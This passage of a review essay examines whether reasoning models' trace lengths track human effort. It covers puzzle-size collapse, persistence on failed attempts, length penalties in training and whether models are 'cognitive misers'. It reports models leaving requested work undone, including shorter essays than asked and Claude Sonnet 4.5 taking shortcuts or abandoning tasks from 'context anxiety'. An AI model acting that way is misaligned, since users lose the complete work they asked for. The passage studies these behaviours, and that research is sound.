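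After Arthur controlled for question length, the alignment correlations for the seven models ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b, and all were reliable. Models and people also tended to make mistakes on the same problems. People were right 82.5 percent of the time on the problems R1 solved but only 47.8 percent of the time on those it got wrong, about what guessing would give.

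Alignment improved when Arthur ran a model many times and averaged the lengths of its traces. The correlation for gpt-oss-20b rose from 0.41 to 0.55 when averaged over 25 runs at its developer's recommended randomness setting. The human figure for each problem was already an average over about 30 people. A single trace may be long or short by luck, which weakens the correlation, so the original figure of 0.57 may understate how well traces match the average person.

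However, Arthur's best single-run model accounted for only 35 percent of the predictable variation in people's average times. Some variation is unpredictable because the averages would differ somewhat with a different group of participants.

### Judging invented words

In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement on a task that has no correct answer in the usual sense. Italian speakers saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, *enfi* or *mavinchi*, seemed closer in meaning. In a second experiment they saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. Each experiment had 50 items and 60 participants. People can do this better than chance because a word's spelling and sound carry faint hints of its meaning.

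Chen and colleagues gave the same items to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, with and without an instruction to answer like a young native speaker of Italian. That made eight correlations between trace length and response time. One was reliable, at 0.28 for o4-mini in the first experiment without the instruction. R1, whose traces had matched people's times so well in the original study, produced correlations between −0.10 and 0.21. Even the one success may be luck. If there were no relationship at all, the chance that at least one of eight independent tests would pass the usual 5 percent threshold is

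1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34.

The same researchers also measured difficulty by how evenly people split between the two options. By that measure, o4-mini did write more on the harder items in the second experiment under both instructions, but R1 again showed no reliable relationship.

With only 50 items, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to count as reliable, so the study could easily have missed alignment as weak as that of Arthur's lowest-scoring models. It would probably have detected a correlation close to 0.57. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models miss the hints in an invented word because they receive it in fragments chosen for how often they occur in text. GPT-4o splits *silargloipe* into *sil*, *arg*, *lo* and *ipe*, and none of these isolates a hint that Italian readers use. Scarce Italian training data may also play a part. In the first experiment, neither reasoning model agreed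 with people's choices reliably more often than chance. When a model lacks the cues that make an item easy or hard for people, there is little reason to expect its effort to follow theirs.

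## What do models do when a problem is too hard for them?

Cross-item alignment doesn't show whether a model gives up when it gets stuck, as some people do, or keeps going. Researchers have reached apparently opposite conclusions. Some found that models' traces get shorter once a puzzle passes a certain size, and concluded that models give up. Others found that models' failed attempts at a problem are longer than their successful ones, while people's failed attempts are shorter, and concluded that models carry on too long.

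### Puzzles of growing size

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third, one disk at a time and never placing a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping two groups of checkers and restacking blocks.

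The Apple researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and used a program to check every move. They allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed almost completely on large ones. DeepSeek-R1 solved the Tower of Hanoi 18.2 percent of the time with 8 disks and almost never with 9.

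The models' reasoning traces got longer as the puzzles grew, then got shorter from about the size where accuracy collapsed, even though most of the models had plenty of their token allowance left. The drop was steepest in OpenAI's o3-mini and mildest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models are much more capable than these, which date from early 2025, so the sizes at which these failed matter less than how their effort changed.

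Estermann and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity*, had already seen something similar in Tents, a logic puzzle about placing tents next to trees on a grid. The traces of o3-mini grew until the grid had about 100 squares, the largest size that any model solved, and then shrank. They suggested a possible "frustration" effect, but they did not find it in DeepSeek-R1, whose traces did shrink on Apple's puzzles, or in the two other models they tested.

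Shorter traces did not necessarily use tokens more efficiently. Shojaee and colleagues extracted every complete solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed in its traces. On small puzzles, it often found the right solution early and then tried wrong ones. On the largest, it often stuck to an early wrong solution and used its remaining tokens without finding a better one.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

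Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the collapse came mostly from the design of the experiment. Listing the moves for the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens per move, or 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens for n disks. That is about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so no model limited to 64,000 tokens could write out the 13-disk solution. Models also cut their lists short before reaching the limit. When someone else reran the puzzle, a model wrote that the pattern continued, "but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

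The River Crossing results had a worse flaw. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, and the experimenters marked models wrong for failing to solve those cases.

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate. The test shows that the models know the famous method, but not that they can carry it out by hand for thousands of moves.

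Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in response. They dropped the towers of more than 12 disks and the crossings with six or more pairs, but they maintain that the collapse is real. With 8 disks, the full list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens, and models typically made their first mistake around move 40 or 50 out of 255. Breaking a rule at move 40 is an error even if the model would later have cut the list short. In River Crossing, most models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves. Giving the models the algorithm did not help.

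A steep fall in accuracy need not mean that anything about the model's approach changed. Lawsen mentions a simple calculation about long outputs. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.9999, its chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Longer lists would therefore contain a mistake more often even if every move were equally easy. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10 disks.

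The shrinking traces matter more than accuracy for judging whether models give up, but Lawsen's comment suggests another explanation for them. On large puzzles, models tend to skip the intermediate states and go straight to the final list of moves. If so, part of the work has moved from the trace to the answer, and a count of reasoning tokens misses it. That could explain some of the drop in trace length on the Tower of Hanoi, but it is unlikely to explain a drop on puzzles whose solutions take a dozen moves.

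### The same puzzle in smaller pieces

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether long outputs caused the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves, then gave it the resulting position and asked again. It still failed consistently from about 8 disks. Tokens per request rose with the number of disks while the model could still solve the puzzle, and dropped once it could not.

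This is the best evidence that the fall in effort is not just a way to avoid a long list, though it comes from one model and 10 runs at each size. The average also covers only the requests before the first mistake. If requests near the start of the puzzle need less reasoning, early failures alone would lower the average.

The researchers then had two copies of the model take turns, each continuing from the other's moves. The pair did worse than the model alone, struggling with as few as 4 disks. Its token use stayed high even when it failed, whereas the model alone had written less when it failed. In most runs the pair kept making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

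River Crossing showed a third pattern. When tested only on solvable versions, Gemini handled up to 100 pairs with a boat for four and used few tokens. It succeeded least often with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. It also used the most tokens on those versions, so it did not reduce its effort on the hardest ones.

### Gorelik's comparison with human disengagement

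Gorelik (2025), in *Not an Illusion but a Manifestation*, uses dual-process theory to interpret the rise and fall of trace length. Gorelik compares the shrinking trace to a person withdrawing System 2 effort from a task that has become hopeless, and calls the fall "a feature of bounded rational systems" rather than a bug. Psychologists have evidence that people behave this way, including the experiment in which effort rose with difficulty until the task became impossible.

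The evidence that Gorelik relies on most is weaker. In 1966 Kahneman and Jackson Beatty measured the width of people's pupils while they memorised strings of digits. Gorelik sets curves from this study, which rise and then fall, beside Apple's similarly shaped curves. But the horizontal axis of Apple's graph is the size of the puzzle, while that of the pupil graph is time within a single trial. The pupil graph has only two curves, for six and seven digits, which rise as people take the digits in and fall as they repeat them back. It does not show people giving up as the load grows.

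Gorelik presents the article as a hypothesis and ran no experiments. One proposed test is to compare people's pupil size with models' token counts on the same puzzles. Another is to see whether models recover after a "rest", as tired people do. They probably would not, since a pause leaves the model's weights and input unchanged. A third proposal tests the claim more directly by varying the apparent chance of success to see whether effort changes. If a model withdraws effort because success looks unlikely, its traces should shorten when a puzzle merely looks hopeless.

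Until someone does this, the shrinking traces have several possible explanations. The model may write less because the task is too hard for it, it may fail because it wrote too little, or it may have moved its work into the answer.

### Successful and failed attempts at one problem

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, asks how the length of an attempt relates to whether it succeeds. Wang separates two things that a correlation across problems does not distinguish. *Difficulty registration* is spending more time on harder problems. *Deliberation allocation* is how a person or a model distributes further work after meeting the difficulty. Two solvers could match on the first and differ on the second.

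The data come from de Varda and colleagues' release and the human studies behind it. Wang used three of the tasks:

- H-ARC, the coloured-grid puzzles, with 400 problems and 4,091 human attempts
- INTUIT, the judgments about short stories, with 144 problems and 1,536 human attempts
- Cortes, the relational problems, with 86 problems and 20,052 human attempts

Six reasoning models with downloadable weights had tried the same problems. Wang left out arithmetic because the models made no mistakes on it.

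Comparing all the successful attempts with all the failed ones would be misleading, because hard problems both take longer and go wrong more often. Suppose ten people try an easy puzzle. Nine solve it in 20 seconds and one gives up after 10. Ten more try a hard puzzle, which one person solves in 80 seconds and nine abandon after 40. The averages are

successful: (9 × 20 + 1 × 80) / 10 = 26 seconds,
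failed: (1 × 10 + 9 × 40) / 10 = 37 seconds.

Failure seems to take longer, although on each puzzle the person who succeeded worked twice as long as the person who failed.

A regression with item fixed effects avoids this mistake by giving every problem its own baseline. It estimates how long attempts at that problem usually last, and then asks whether the successful ones run above or below the baseline. In simplified form, Wang's equation is

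log(duration) = problem + solver + *β* × correct + *β*ₘ × correct × model.

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "model" is 1 for a language model and 0 for a person. *β* measures how much longer people's successful attempts are than their failed ones, and *β*ₘ, the interaction, measures how much models differ from people in this respect. Logarithms make seconds and tokens comparable by turning them into proportional changes.

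On H-ARC the interaction was −0.66, with a 95 percent interval from −0.81 to −0.50. Since e^−0.66 is about 0.52, the ratio of successful to failed duration was only about half as large for models as for people. Wang also fitted people and models separately:

| | People | Models | Interaction (fitted together) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-ARC | +0.24 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| INTUIT | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
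| Cortes | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

On H-ARC, people's successful attempts were about 27 percent longer than their failed ones, while models' successful traces were about 24 percent shorter than their failed ones. INTUIT shows the same pattern, though the human difference there could easily be due to chance. Models still tended to write longer traces on the H-ARC problems that took people longer, so they responded to difficulty somewhat as people did but allocated their effort differently.

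The H-ARC records suggest why people's failures were shorter. The program logged every change participants made to a grid. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people stopped early while others worked hard. When Wang adjusted for the number of changes, the human slope fell by about half, from 0.24 to 0.13, so success was partly associated with doing more work on the grid. The slope was also larger on the hardest quarter of the problems (0.32) than on the easiest (0.13), as one would expect if people mostly abandon hard problems.

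Failed model traces differed from successful ones in content as well as length. At comparable lengths, failed traces on H-ARC contained more phrases such as "wait" and "hmm", and failed traces on Cortes repeated more of their own wording. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, also wrote longer outputs on Cortes when it was wrong. Models may therefore tend to write longer outputs when wrong even before reasoning training.

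### Weak points in the comparison

On Cortes, the result depends on whether models are fitted separately or together with people. Fitted separately, models look like people, with longer traces on successful attempts (a slope of +0.31). Fitted together with people, their slope changes to −0.50, because people's times largely set the baseline for each problem. The joint fit contains 13,540 human attempts and only 348 model attempts on 58 shared problems. If a problem is quick for people but hard for models, a model's long, wrong trace counts as far above the baseline. Fitting models separately removes this difference between problems, because their own traces set the baseline.

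Each model also made only five to eight errors on Cortes, so a few unusual traces could decide the result. On H-ARC, correct answers are scarce instead, as the four best-represented models solved only about 5 to 20 percent of the puzzles that Wang could score. But there the separate and joint fits agree on the direction.

Another limit in all three tasks is that the data contain only one answer per model and problem, so when Wang holds the problem fixed, the comparison is between different models. A problem might be easy for one model, perhaps because it saw a similar one in training, and hard for another. The second model would then write more and fail more often, but not necessarily because it persisted with a problem it couldn't solve. The human data have a similar gap because they do not identify participants. People who solve hard puzzles may simply be more patient than those who don't,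 which could explain the results without anyone having decided to abandon a particular attempt.

### Many attempts by the same model

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) filled this gap for models in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* They collected 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models, on 300 competition maths questions and 198 advanced science questions, and subtracted each question's average, much as Wang's baselines do. In most of the models, shorter traces were more often right. The relationship was clearest on hard maths questions and mixed on easy ones.

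Correct answers also tended to be shorter in other experiments. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, sampled five answers per question from several models. The correct answers were shorter on average for every model and every set of questions, and the gap was larger in weaker models. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compares ten answers to each of 150 maths problems from two small models. Wrong answers were longer than correct ones by 5,541 tokens in one model and 5,910 in the other. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the shortest of a model's traces for a question was up to 34.5 percentage points more likely to be correct than the longest.

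Wang's finding about models is therefore solid, even though Wang's own data could not establish it for any single model. The finding about people does not yet have such support, because no participant in these studies tried the same problem repeatedly, and anyone who did would remember it.

A model that writes until it has an answer that seems to check out will often write the most when it fails. Similarly, someone looking for lost keys stops on finding them, so the longest searches are often the unsuccessful ones. On H-ARC, people's failed searches were shorter than their successful ones, most likely because some people gave up.

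Continuing to reason can also do harm. Feng and colleagues found that the share of steps in a trace that belonged to abandoned approaches predicted wrong answers better than the trace's length did. When they deleted a failed branch from an incorrect trace and let the model continue, accuracy rose substantially. Abandoned text remains in the model's input and seems to influence what comes next. When Zeng and colleagues made models continue past their first answer by adding words like "Wait", the models rarely corrected a wrong answer, and a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 kept its original wrong answer 72 percent of the time.

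Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied when models reverse their earlier reasoning. They generated 100 reasoning traces from the small model Qwen3-8B for each of 60 problems from the AIME, an American school maths competition, and had the same model score each line for how strongly it reversed earlier work. Correct traces also contained reversals, and on the 2024 problems the first substantial one came earlier in correct traces (after about 2,000 words) than in wrong ones (about 3,000). But wrong traces had far more reversals near the end. In the last twentieth of a trace, 21 to 25 percent of the lines in wrong traces were substantial reversals, compared with 4 to 5 percent in correct ones. These figures pool all the problems, so part of the difference may arise because harder problems supplied more of the wrong traces.

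### Giving up on a puzzle and giving up on an attempt

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports in the same passage that wrong answers often come with longer traces and that models reason too little about complex problems. These findings don't contradict each other, because the first compares attempts at one problem and the second compares problems of different sizes. For example, a model could show both patterns if its traces averaged 5,000 tokens when it solved a medium-sized puzzle, 10,000 when it failed that puzzle, and 4,000 on a huge puzzle it never solved.

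The two sets of evidence also barely overlap, since the persistence shows up on problems that a model sometimes solves and the shrinking traces on problems that it never solves. Feng and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues and *ShorterBetter* all leave out questions that a model got wrong every time, because there is no successful trace to compare with. Their analyses would therefore exclude any puzzle in the region where accuracy reaches zero.

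The interpretations conflict. Models mostly prolong attempts that are going badly, whereas people withdraw effort when success becomes unlikely. Gorelik's analogy might still hold for how much work a model sets out to do, but not for when it stops. A model could write less because something in the question, such as the number of disks, resembles problems on which long traces never earned a reward in training. It would not need to judge how the current attempt is going. This explanation would fit River Crossing with five pairs, which looks like a small puzzle and drew long, mostly unsuccessful traces. It fits the two-model version of the Tower of Hanoi less well, because the number of disks was the same and effort stayed high.

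Researchers could test this with puzzles that look small but have no solution. The impossible River Crossing puzzles that Shojaee and colleagues removed would work well, provided that "impossible" counts as the correct answer. A solver that keeps track of its progress should eventually stop and say the puzzle is impossible, while one that judges a puzzle by how it looks should search for about as long as it does on solvable puzzles of the same size. Giving people the same puzzles would show whether they are better than models at noticing that a puzzle has no solution.

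## Can a language model be a cognitive miser?

To be a cognitive miser, a model must be able to do better, leave that ability unused, and do so because using it would burden the model itself. Some researchers now call models lazy, and a model that writes less on a puzzle it cannot solve looks as if it is saving effort, but writing less doesn't show that it meets all three conditions. Researchers can test the first two by giving the same model a different instruction. The third is harder to test, because it isn't obvious what a model would be saving.

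### Two meanings of "lazy"

Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, use "laziness" to mean cutting an answer short or leaving out parts that the user asked for. In one test, they asked GPT-4o and a DeepSeek reasoning model for a 1,000-word essay. GPT-4o wrote 326 words and DeepSeek wrote 130. When also told to be as exhaustive as possible, GPT-4o wrote 988 words and DeepSeek wrote 712. GPT-4o could evidently write an essay of about the requested length but did not do so by default, so it meets the conditions of ability and non-use on this task.

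The evidence is thin, though. Ma and Liu tested only three prompts, and they raised the randomness setting when they added the instruction. When they asked GPT-4o for 8 to 10 challenges in aligning AI with human values, it gave five, and the answer was slightly shorter with the extra instruction (269 words instead of 299). Answer length is also a poor measure of effort for a reasoning model, which may write a long trace before a short reply.

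Omissions can also be ordinary errors rather than a way of saving effort. If a model follows any single instruction 90 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, it will follow ten instructions at once only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent of the time. Ma and Liu cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o followed all ten about 15 percent of the time, and in which having the model check and repair its own answer doubled the success rate.

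Newer agents also leave work unfinished. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases, and most incomplete runs ended because the agent stopped before using all its permitted actions. But when the researchers gave the agents a verified route through each case, the pass rate of Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 29.8 to 91.5 percent, and that of Muse Spark 1.2 from 44.0 to 97.2 percent. Most of the agents' failures therefore came from not finding the route. More effort alone might not have helped them find it, just as it might not help a young child who doesn't understand "a dollar more" solve the bat-and-ball problem.

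Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *D-CORE*, use "lazy reasoning" for nearly the opposite behaviour. They studied Qwen3 models on tasks that require calling software tools over several turns of a conversation. Qwen3-8B wrote long traces in which it did very little to break the task into parts and kept re-examining what it had already written. Such traces were more common where the model failed more. They suggest that models fall back on trial and error when they cannot divide up a task. Training Qwen3-8B to divide up tasks raised its score on multi-turn tasks from 33.0 to 63.8 percent.

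One word therefore covers a model that writes less than it could and a model that writes a lot to little purpose. The second model saves nothing by replacing useful steps with idle ones, because a token that repeats an earlier remark takes as much computation as one that begins a useful plan. This makes it different from a person who tidies the desk instead of starting a report because the report is harder.

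### Who pays for a token

Extra tokens use chips and electricity and keep the user waiting, but producing them leaves the network no worse off. Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, write that a longer message "simply does not cost more 'effort'" for a neural network.

The evidence comes from small networks that invent a language. A sender network is given an object and produces a message, and a receiver network must identify the object from the message. People tend to give common things short names, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. But networks in a 2019 experiment made their messages as long as the rules allowed, because longer messages are easier to tell apart. With ten symbols, there are 10 possible messages of length one and 100,000 of length five.

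The human pattern appeared only after researchers made senders "lazy", their term for penalising long messages, and trained receivers to guess as early as possible. These networks had learned nothing from human writing, so their lack of brevity before these changes is fairly clean evidence that it doesn't come naturally to a neural network.

A cost could still enter in several places, and they differ in who bears it:

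- The developer and the user pay for computation and waiting time. This is like the manager who wants the clerk to spend only a minute on each letter.
- Training can apply a pressure. If shorter outputs earn more reward, they become more probable. Once training ends, the model has no more reward to lose.
- A model could weigh a cost while it reasons. Something in its situation, such as how much room it has left, would make it more likely to stop, and it would stop sooner as the cost rose or the stakes fell.

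Only a cost of the last kind would make the model itself a miser, though training could be how the model acquires it.

### What training charges for length

Under the simplest reward for reasoning, a model earns the same reward for a correct answer whether it uses 50 tokens or 2,000, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. In *Harnessing the Reasoning Economy*, a survey of efficient reasoning, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) link this kind of reward to excessive checking on simple tasks. An extra check doesn't reduce the reward, but a wrong answer forfeits all of it. On this account, rewarding only correctness also trains models to be wordy.

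Developers often train models to produce answers that people prefer, which can make the answers longer or shorter. Galke and Raviv report that raters tend to judge longer answers more helpful, and Wang and colleagues cite a training dataset in which the longer of two answers was preferred 63.1 percent of the time. Ma and Liu hypothesize that GPT-4o's raters instead marked down long-winded answers. In either case, the model learns what readers like, which doesn't give it a reason to save its own effort.

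Some developers do put a price on tokens. *FrogNano* (2026) describes the training of a small coding agent with a free allowance of *N* tokens. A successful run that uses *n* tokens earns

1 if *n* ≤ *N*, and 1 − *α* ln(*n*/*N*) if *n* > *N*,

where *α* sets how steep the charge is. If *α* is 0.1, a run that uses twice the allowance earns about 0.93, and one that uses ten times the allowance earns about 0.77. Failed runs pay no charge for length, so that the agent can explore. A side effect is that this reward gives the agent no reason to abandon a failing attempt early, which may be part of why some models persist when people would give up.

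Developers can also vary the penalty for using tokens. In *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), the penalty on a correct answer shrinks when the model rarely solves the problem, so it can reason for longer on hard ones. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes another method, which gradually lowers the token limit during training. In all of these schemes, the developer decides how strongly to limit token use.

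A fixed penalty on length causes trouble because an answer can be short for good or bad reasons. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of a model that suggests search queries. It may write little because the user's intent is obvious, or because it guessed a popular query without looking at the input. Under a fixed penalty, training eventually removed the model's reasoning faster than the model could learn to do without it.

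Lee and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems. All the runs below gave a bonus for short correct answers. One of them also made the reward for wrong answers depend on length, with a weight 30 times smaller. After 1,200 training steps the results on a standard set of 500 problems were:

| | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
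| Bonus on correct answers only, one run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Bonus on correct answers only, another run | 59.6% | 591 |
| Small length term on wrong answers as well | 65.8% | 901 |

They trace the effect of so small a term to the training method, which has the model answer each question several times and scores each answer against the others. The score is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group consists of two wrong answers, 1,000 and 1,010 tokens long, with a charge of *β* per token. Their rewards are −1,000*β* and −1,010*β*. Each is 5*β* from the average and the standard deviation is also 5*β*, so the scores are

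5*β* / 5*β* = 1 and −5*β* / 5*β* = −1.

The size of the penalty *β* cancels out, so however small it is, training pushes the model towards a shorter wrong answer over a longer one as strongly as it would push it towards a right answer over a wrong one.

The experiment only partly supports this explanation. The reward formula that Lee and colleagues print for these runs gives short wrong answers a lower reward than long wrong ones, the reverse of what their analysis assumes. One of the two runs without a length term also collapsed.

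The collapsed models write little and make more mistakes, as a cognitive miser might, but they may have lost the ability to reason at length. Training changed their weights, and Lee and colleagues did not test whether they could still reason at length if asked. A person who saves effort is still able to use more, so if these models have lost that ability, they do not meet the first condition for being misers.

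Collapse can be avoided. Lee and colleagues cut token use by about 62 percent at similar accuracy by limiting the bonus to correct answers and easing the pressure whenever accuracy fell. *Thinkless* (2025) trains a model to choose between reasoning and answering directly, and trains the quality of its answers separately. Its model learned to answer directly mainly when the question was simple, which makes it sensibly frugal rather than a miser.

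### The path of least resistance

Models can drop written reasoning even when the reward doesn't penalize length. In *Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared two rewards. The strict one required a format that many developers use, in which the model writes its reasoning in one marked block and its answer in another. The looser one accepted any mixture of thinking and answer blocks, including an answer block alone. Under both, the model gained 3 points for a correct answer and lost 5 for a wrong one.

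In every run with the looser reward, the models ended up writing only an answer block. This held for six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, on maths, coding and logic, and for three training algorithms. The researchers had expected the models to think longer on hard problems and skip the thinking on easy ones.

Accuracy was usually lower after the looser training. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, Gemma-3 12B scored 94.6 percent after strict training and 86.4 percent after the looser kind. Strict training did better in 21 of 24 combinations of model and task, and the differences in the other three were under one point. In one puzzle, four boys buy a boat for $60. The first pays half of what the others pay together, the second a third and the third a quarter, so they pay $20, $15 and $12, and the fourth pays $13. Qwen-2.5 7B solved this with equations after strict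 training, but after the looser training it answered 10 with no working.

Sanyal and colleagues then tested how strong the preference was, using three formats. The easy one required only a boxed final answer, the medium one also put the answer in an answer block, and the hard one added a thinking block before it, so a response in the hard format satisfied all three. When the formats earned equal rewards, the models learned the easy one first, then the medium one and then the hard one.

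Next they made the medium format worth twice as much as the easy one and the hard format four times as much. A response that met all three format requirements now earned 7 points for format, while one that met only the easy requirement earned at most 1. According to the abstract, the collapse persisted, but the paper's account of the learning curves is less dramatic. For the first 150 to 200 steps the models improved only on the easy format, and then the scores for the medium and hard formats rose together. The larger rewards did not change what the models learned first, but they eventually got the models to write a thinking block.

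In a last variant, the formats were all worth the same, and a response could satisfy only one. Every run settled on the easy one. That format allowed any amount of text before the boxed answer, so a model could satisfy it and still reason at length. The result therefore isn't clear evidence of a pure preference for less work.

The looser reward had a similar loophole. In two of the three examples that Sanyal and colleagues print, the model trained on it starts working through the problem inside the answer block, with phrases like "First, we need to find". In those cases, the training removed the separate reasoning block more than the reasoning itself. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports a similar shift in models with a thinking mode and a direct mode. Training in the direct mode improved their answers, and much of the gain came from reasoning that had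 moved into the direct answers. Sanyal and colleagues' models did write much less overall, however, and their loss of accuracy suggests that some of the reasoning they dropped was useful.

The instructions may have contributed too. The looser ones allowed models to think if they were "not comfortable answering the question". Sanyal and colleagues consider this wording neutral, but it suggests thinking is for doubtful cases, whereas the strict instructions required it every time.

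Whether these models were saving effort depends on what the training rewarded. The reward did not penalize length, so shorter responses earned nothing extra. Using a simple format earned a reward almost every time, while the models could not reliably produce correct answers, so they learned the format first.

Another experiment supports this reading. Training usually includes a penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for moving far from the model's original behaviour. The model learned the answer-only shortcut when this penalty was weak, but not when it was strong, and it received less reward under the strong penalty. In one run, at about step 600, the divergence suddenly jumped, the reward rose and the responses became much shorter. The model therefore had to change a lot to drop the thinking block, rather than drifting into whatever was least work. Sanyal and colleagues conclude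 that training follows "the most immediately learnable gradient signal", meaning the adjustment to the weights that raises the reward soonest.

The resistance in the paper's title is therefore resistance to learning. It explains how training shaped the weights, and it would exist even if long and short answers took the same amount of compute to produce. The finding may not hold for much larger models, for which none of these formats would be hard to learn.

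### Prices a model might weigh while it works

The effort setting mostly reflects how much effort the user wants. In *BABA-Bench*, setting Gemini 3.7 Flash to low reasoning cut its pass rate from 29.8 to 10.6 percent. The agent left some of its ability unused because the user had asked for less effort. Hu and Wang interpret the setting as a ceiling, which limits effort without giving the model a reason to save any.

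A thinker with its own reasons to save effort would take an easier route whenever one was good enough, however much effort it was allowed. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) finds that agents set to high effort don't do this, and use far more tokens than agents set to low effort even on tasks that both solve. Turning reasoning off doesn't always save money, because some agents then take more steps and read more input.

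Telling a model its budget has little effect if training never attached consequences to that budget. *InnovatorBench* (2025), which tests agents on AI research tasks, reports that a time limit did not influence one agent, and explains that the limit gave it no feedback from which it could learn to be efficient.

People usually work harder for more money, and *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do too. The study gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a grid. Promising the models pay for each correct answer made no difference, and neither did telling them to behave like human participants.

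The result is weaker than it looks, because the experiment left little room for extra effort. The researchers had already set models with adjustable reasoning to high effort and capped all output at 2,048 tokens. Every model already had a perfect score on addition, and some of the harder tasks depended on reading an image correctly. The researchers also only promised payment in the prompt, and a model has no obvious use for money.

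However, the wording of a prompt can affect how much a model does. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) put a short statement before each task they gave to five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When they told the models that a task was probably too difficult and that there was no point in trying hard, the answers became shorter and worse, and another language model rated them as showing less effort. When the models could choose between two tasks, they strongly avoided one described as futile. A promise of $1,000 made the models more likely to choose a task, but such encouragement did not reliably improve their work.

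This comes close to the test Gorelik proposed. Effort does fall when success looks unlikely, but a model trained to follow instructions may take "no point in trying hard" as a request for less effort. The models had also learned from a great deal of writing by people who lose heart when a task seems pointless, and may be imitating them. Both explanations could hold even if effort had no downside for the models. A better test would use reasoning models whose traces researchers could measure, and would lower the apparent chance of success without mentioning effort.

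The best candidate for a resource that a model conserves as it works is space in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, including its own output. In *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that it was near the end of its window, even with plenty of room left. Cognition's engineers called this "context anxiety" and could prevent it by giving the model a window of a million tokens but still stopping it at 200,000.

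The earlier experiments lack this kind of evidence. The engineers changed how much room there appeared to be but not how much was usable, and the model stopped cutting corners. The situation also resembles opportunity cost, because tokens used on one part of a task are not available for the rest.

Even so, the model may have been hurrying to finish in time, not to avoid work as a cognitive miser would. Sonnet 4.5 also wrote more summaries of its progress as its context window got shorter, and sometimes used more tokens on them than on the problem itself. Cognition gives no figures for these observations, which concern one model from 2025.

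### Does the term fit?

A defender of the term can point out that people don't save much energy by avoiding thought either. Evolution or experience may have made them reluctant to think hard because their time was valuable. A length penalty could do the same for a model. During training, each token reduces the model's reward, and afterwards the model tends to stop when more reasoning is unlikely to help enough. If being a miser only means acting as though thinking used up something valuable, it shouldn't matter that the model's tendency comes from a developer's penalty, just as it doesn't matter that ours comes from evolution.

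This is a reasonable argument for models trained this way. It doesn't extend to models in general, because many of them use a lot of computation where saving it would be easiest. A cognitive miser would save effort first on questions like "2 + 2 = ?", where a short answer is just as accurate, but reasoning models have written long traces on such questions. Wang and colleagues list both overthinking and giving up too early as faults of the same family of models. A general dislike of effort would explain giving up early but make overthinking very surprising, while training that rewards the wrong things can explain both.

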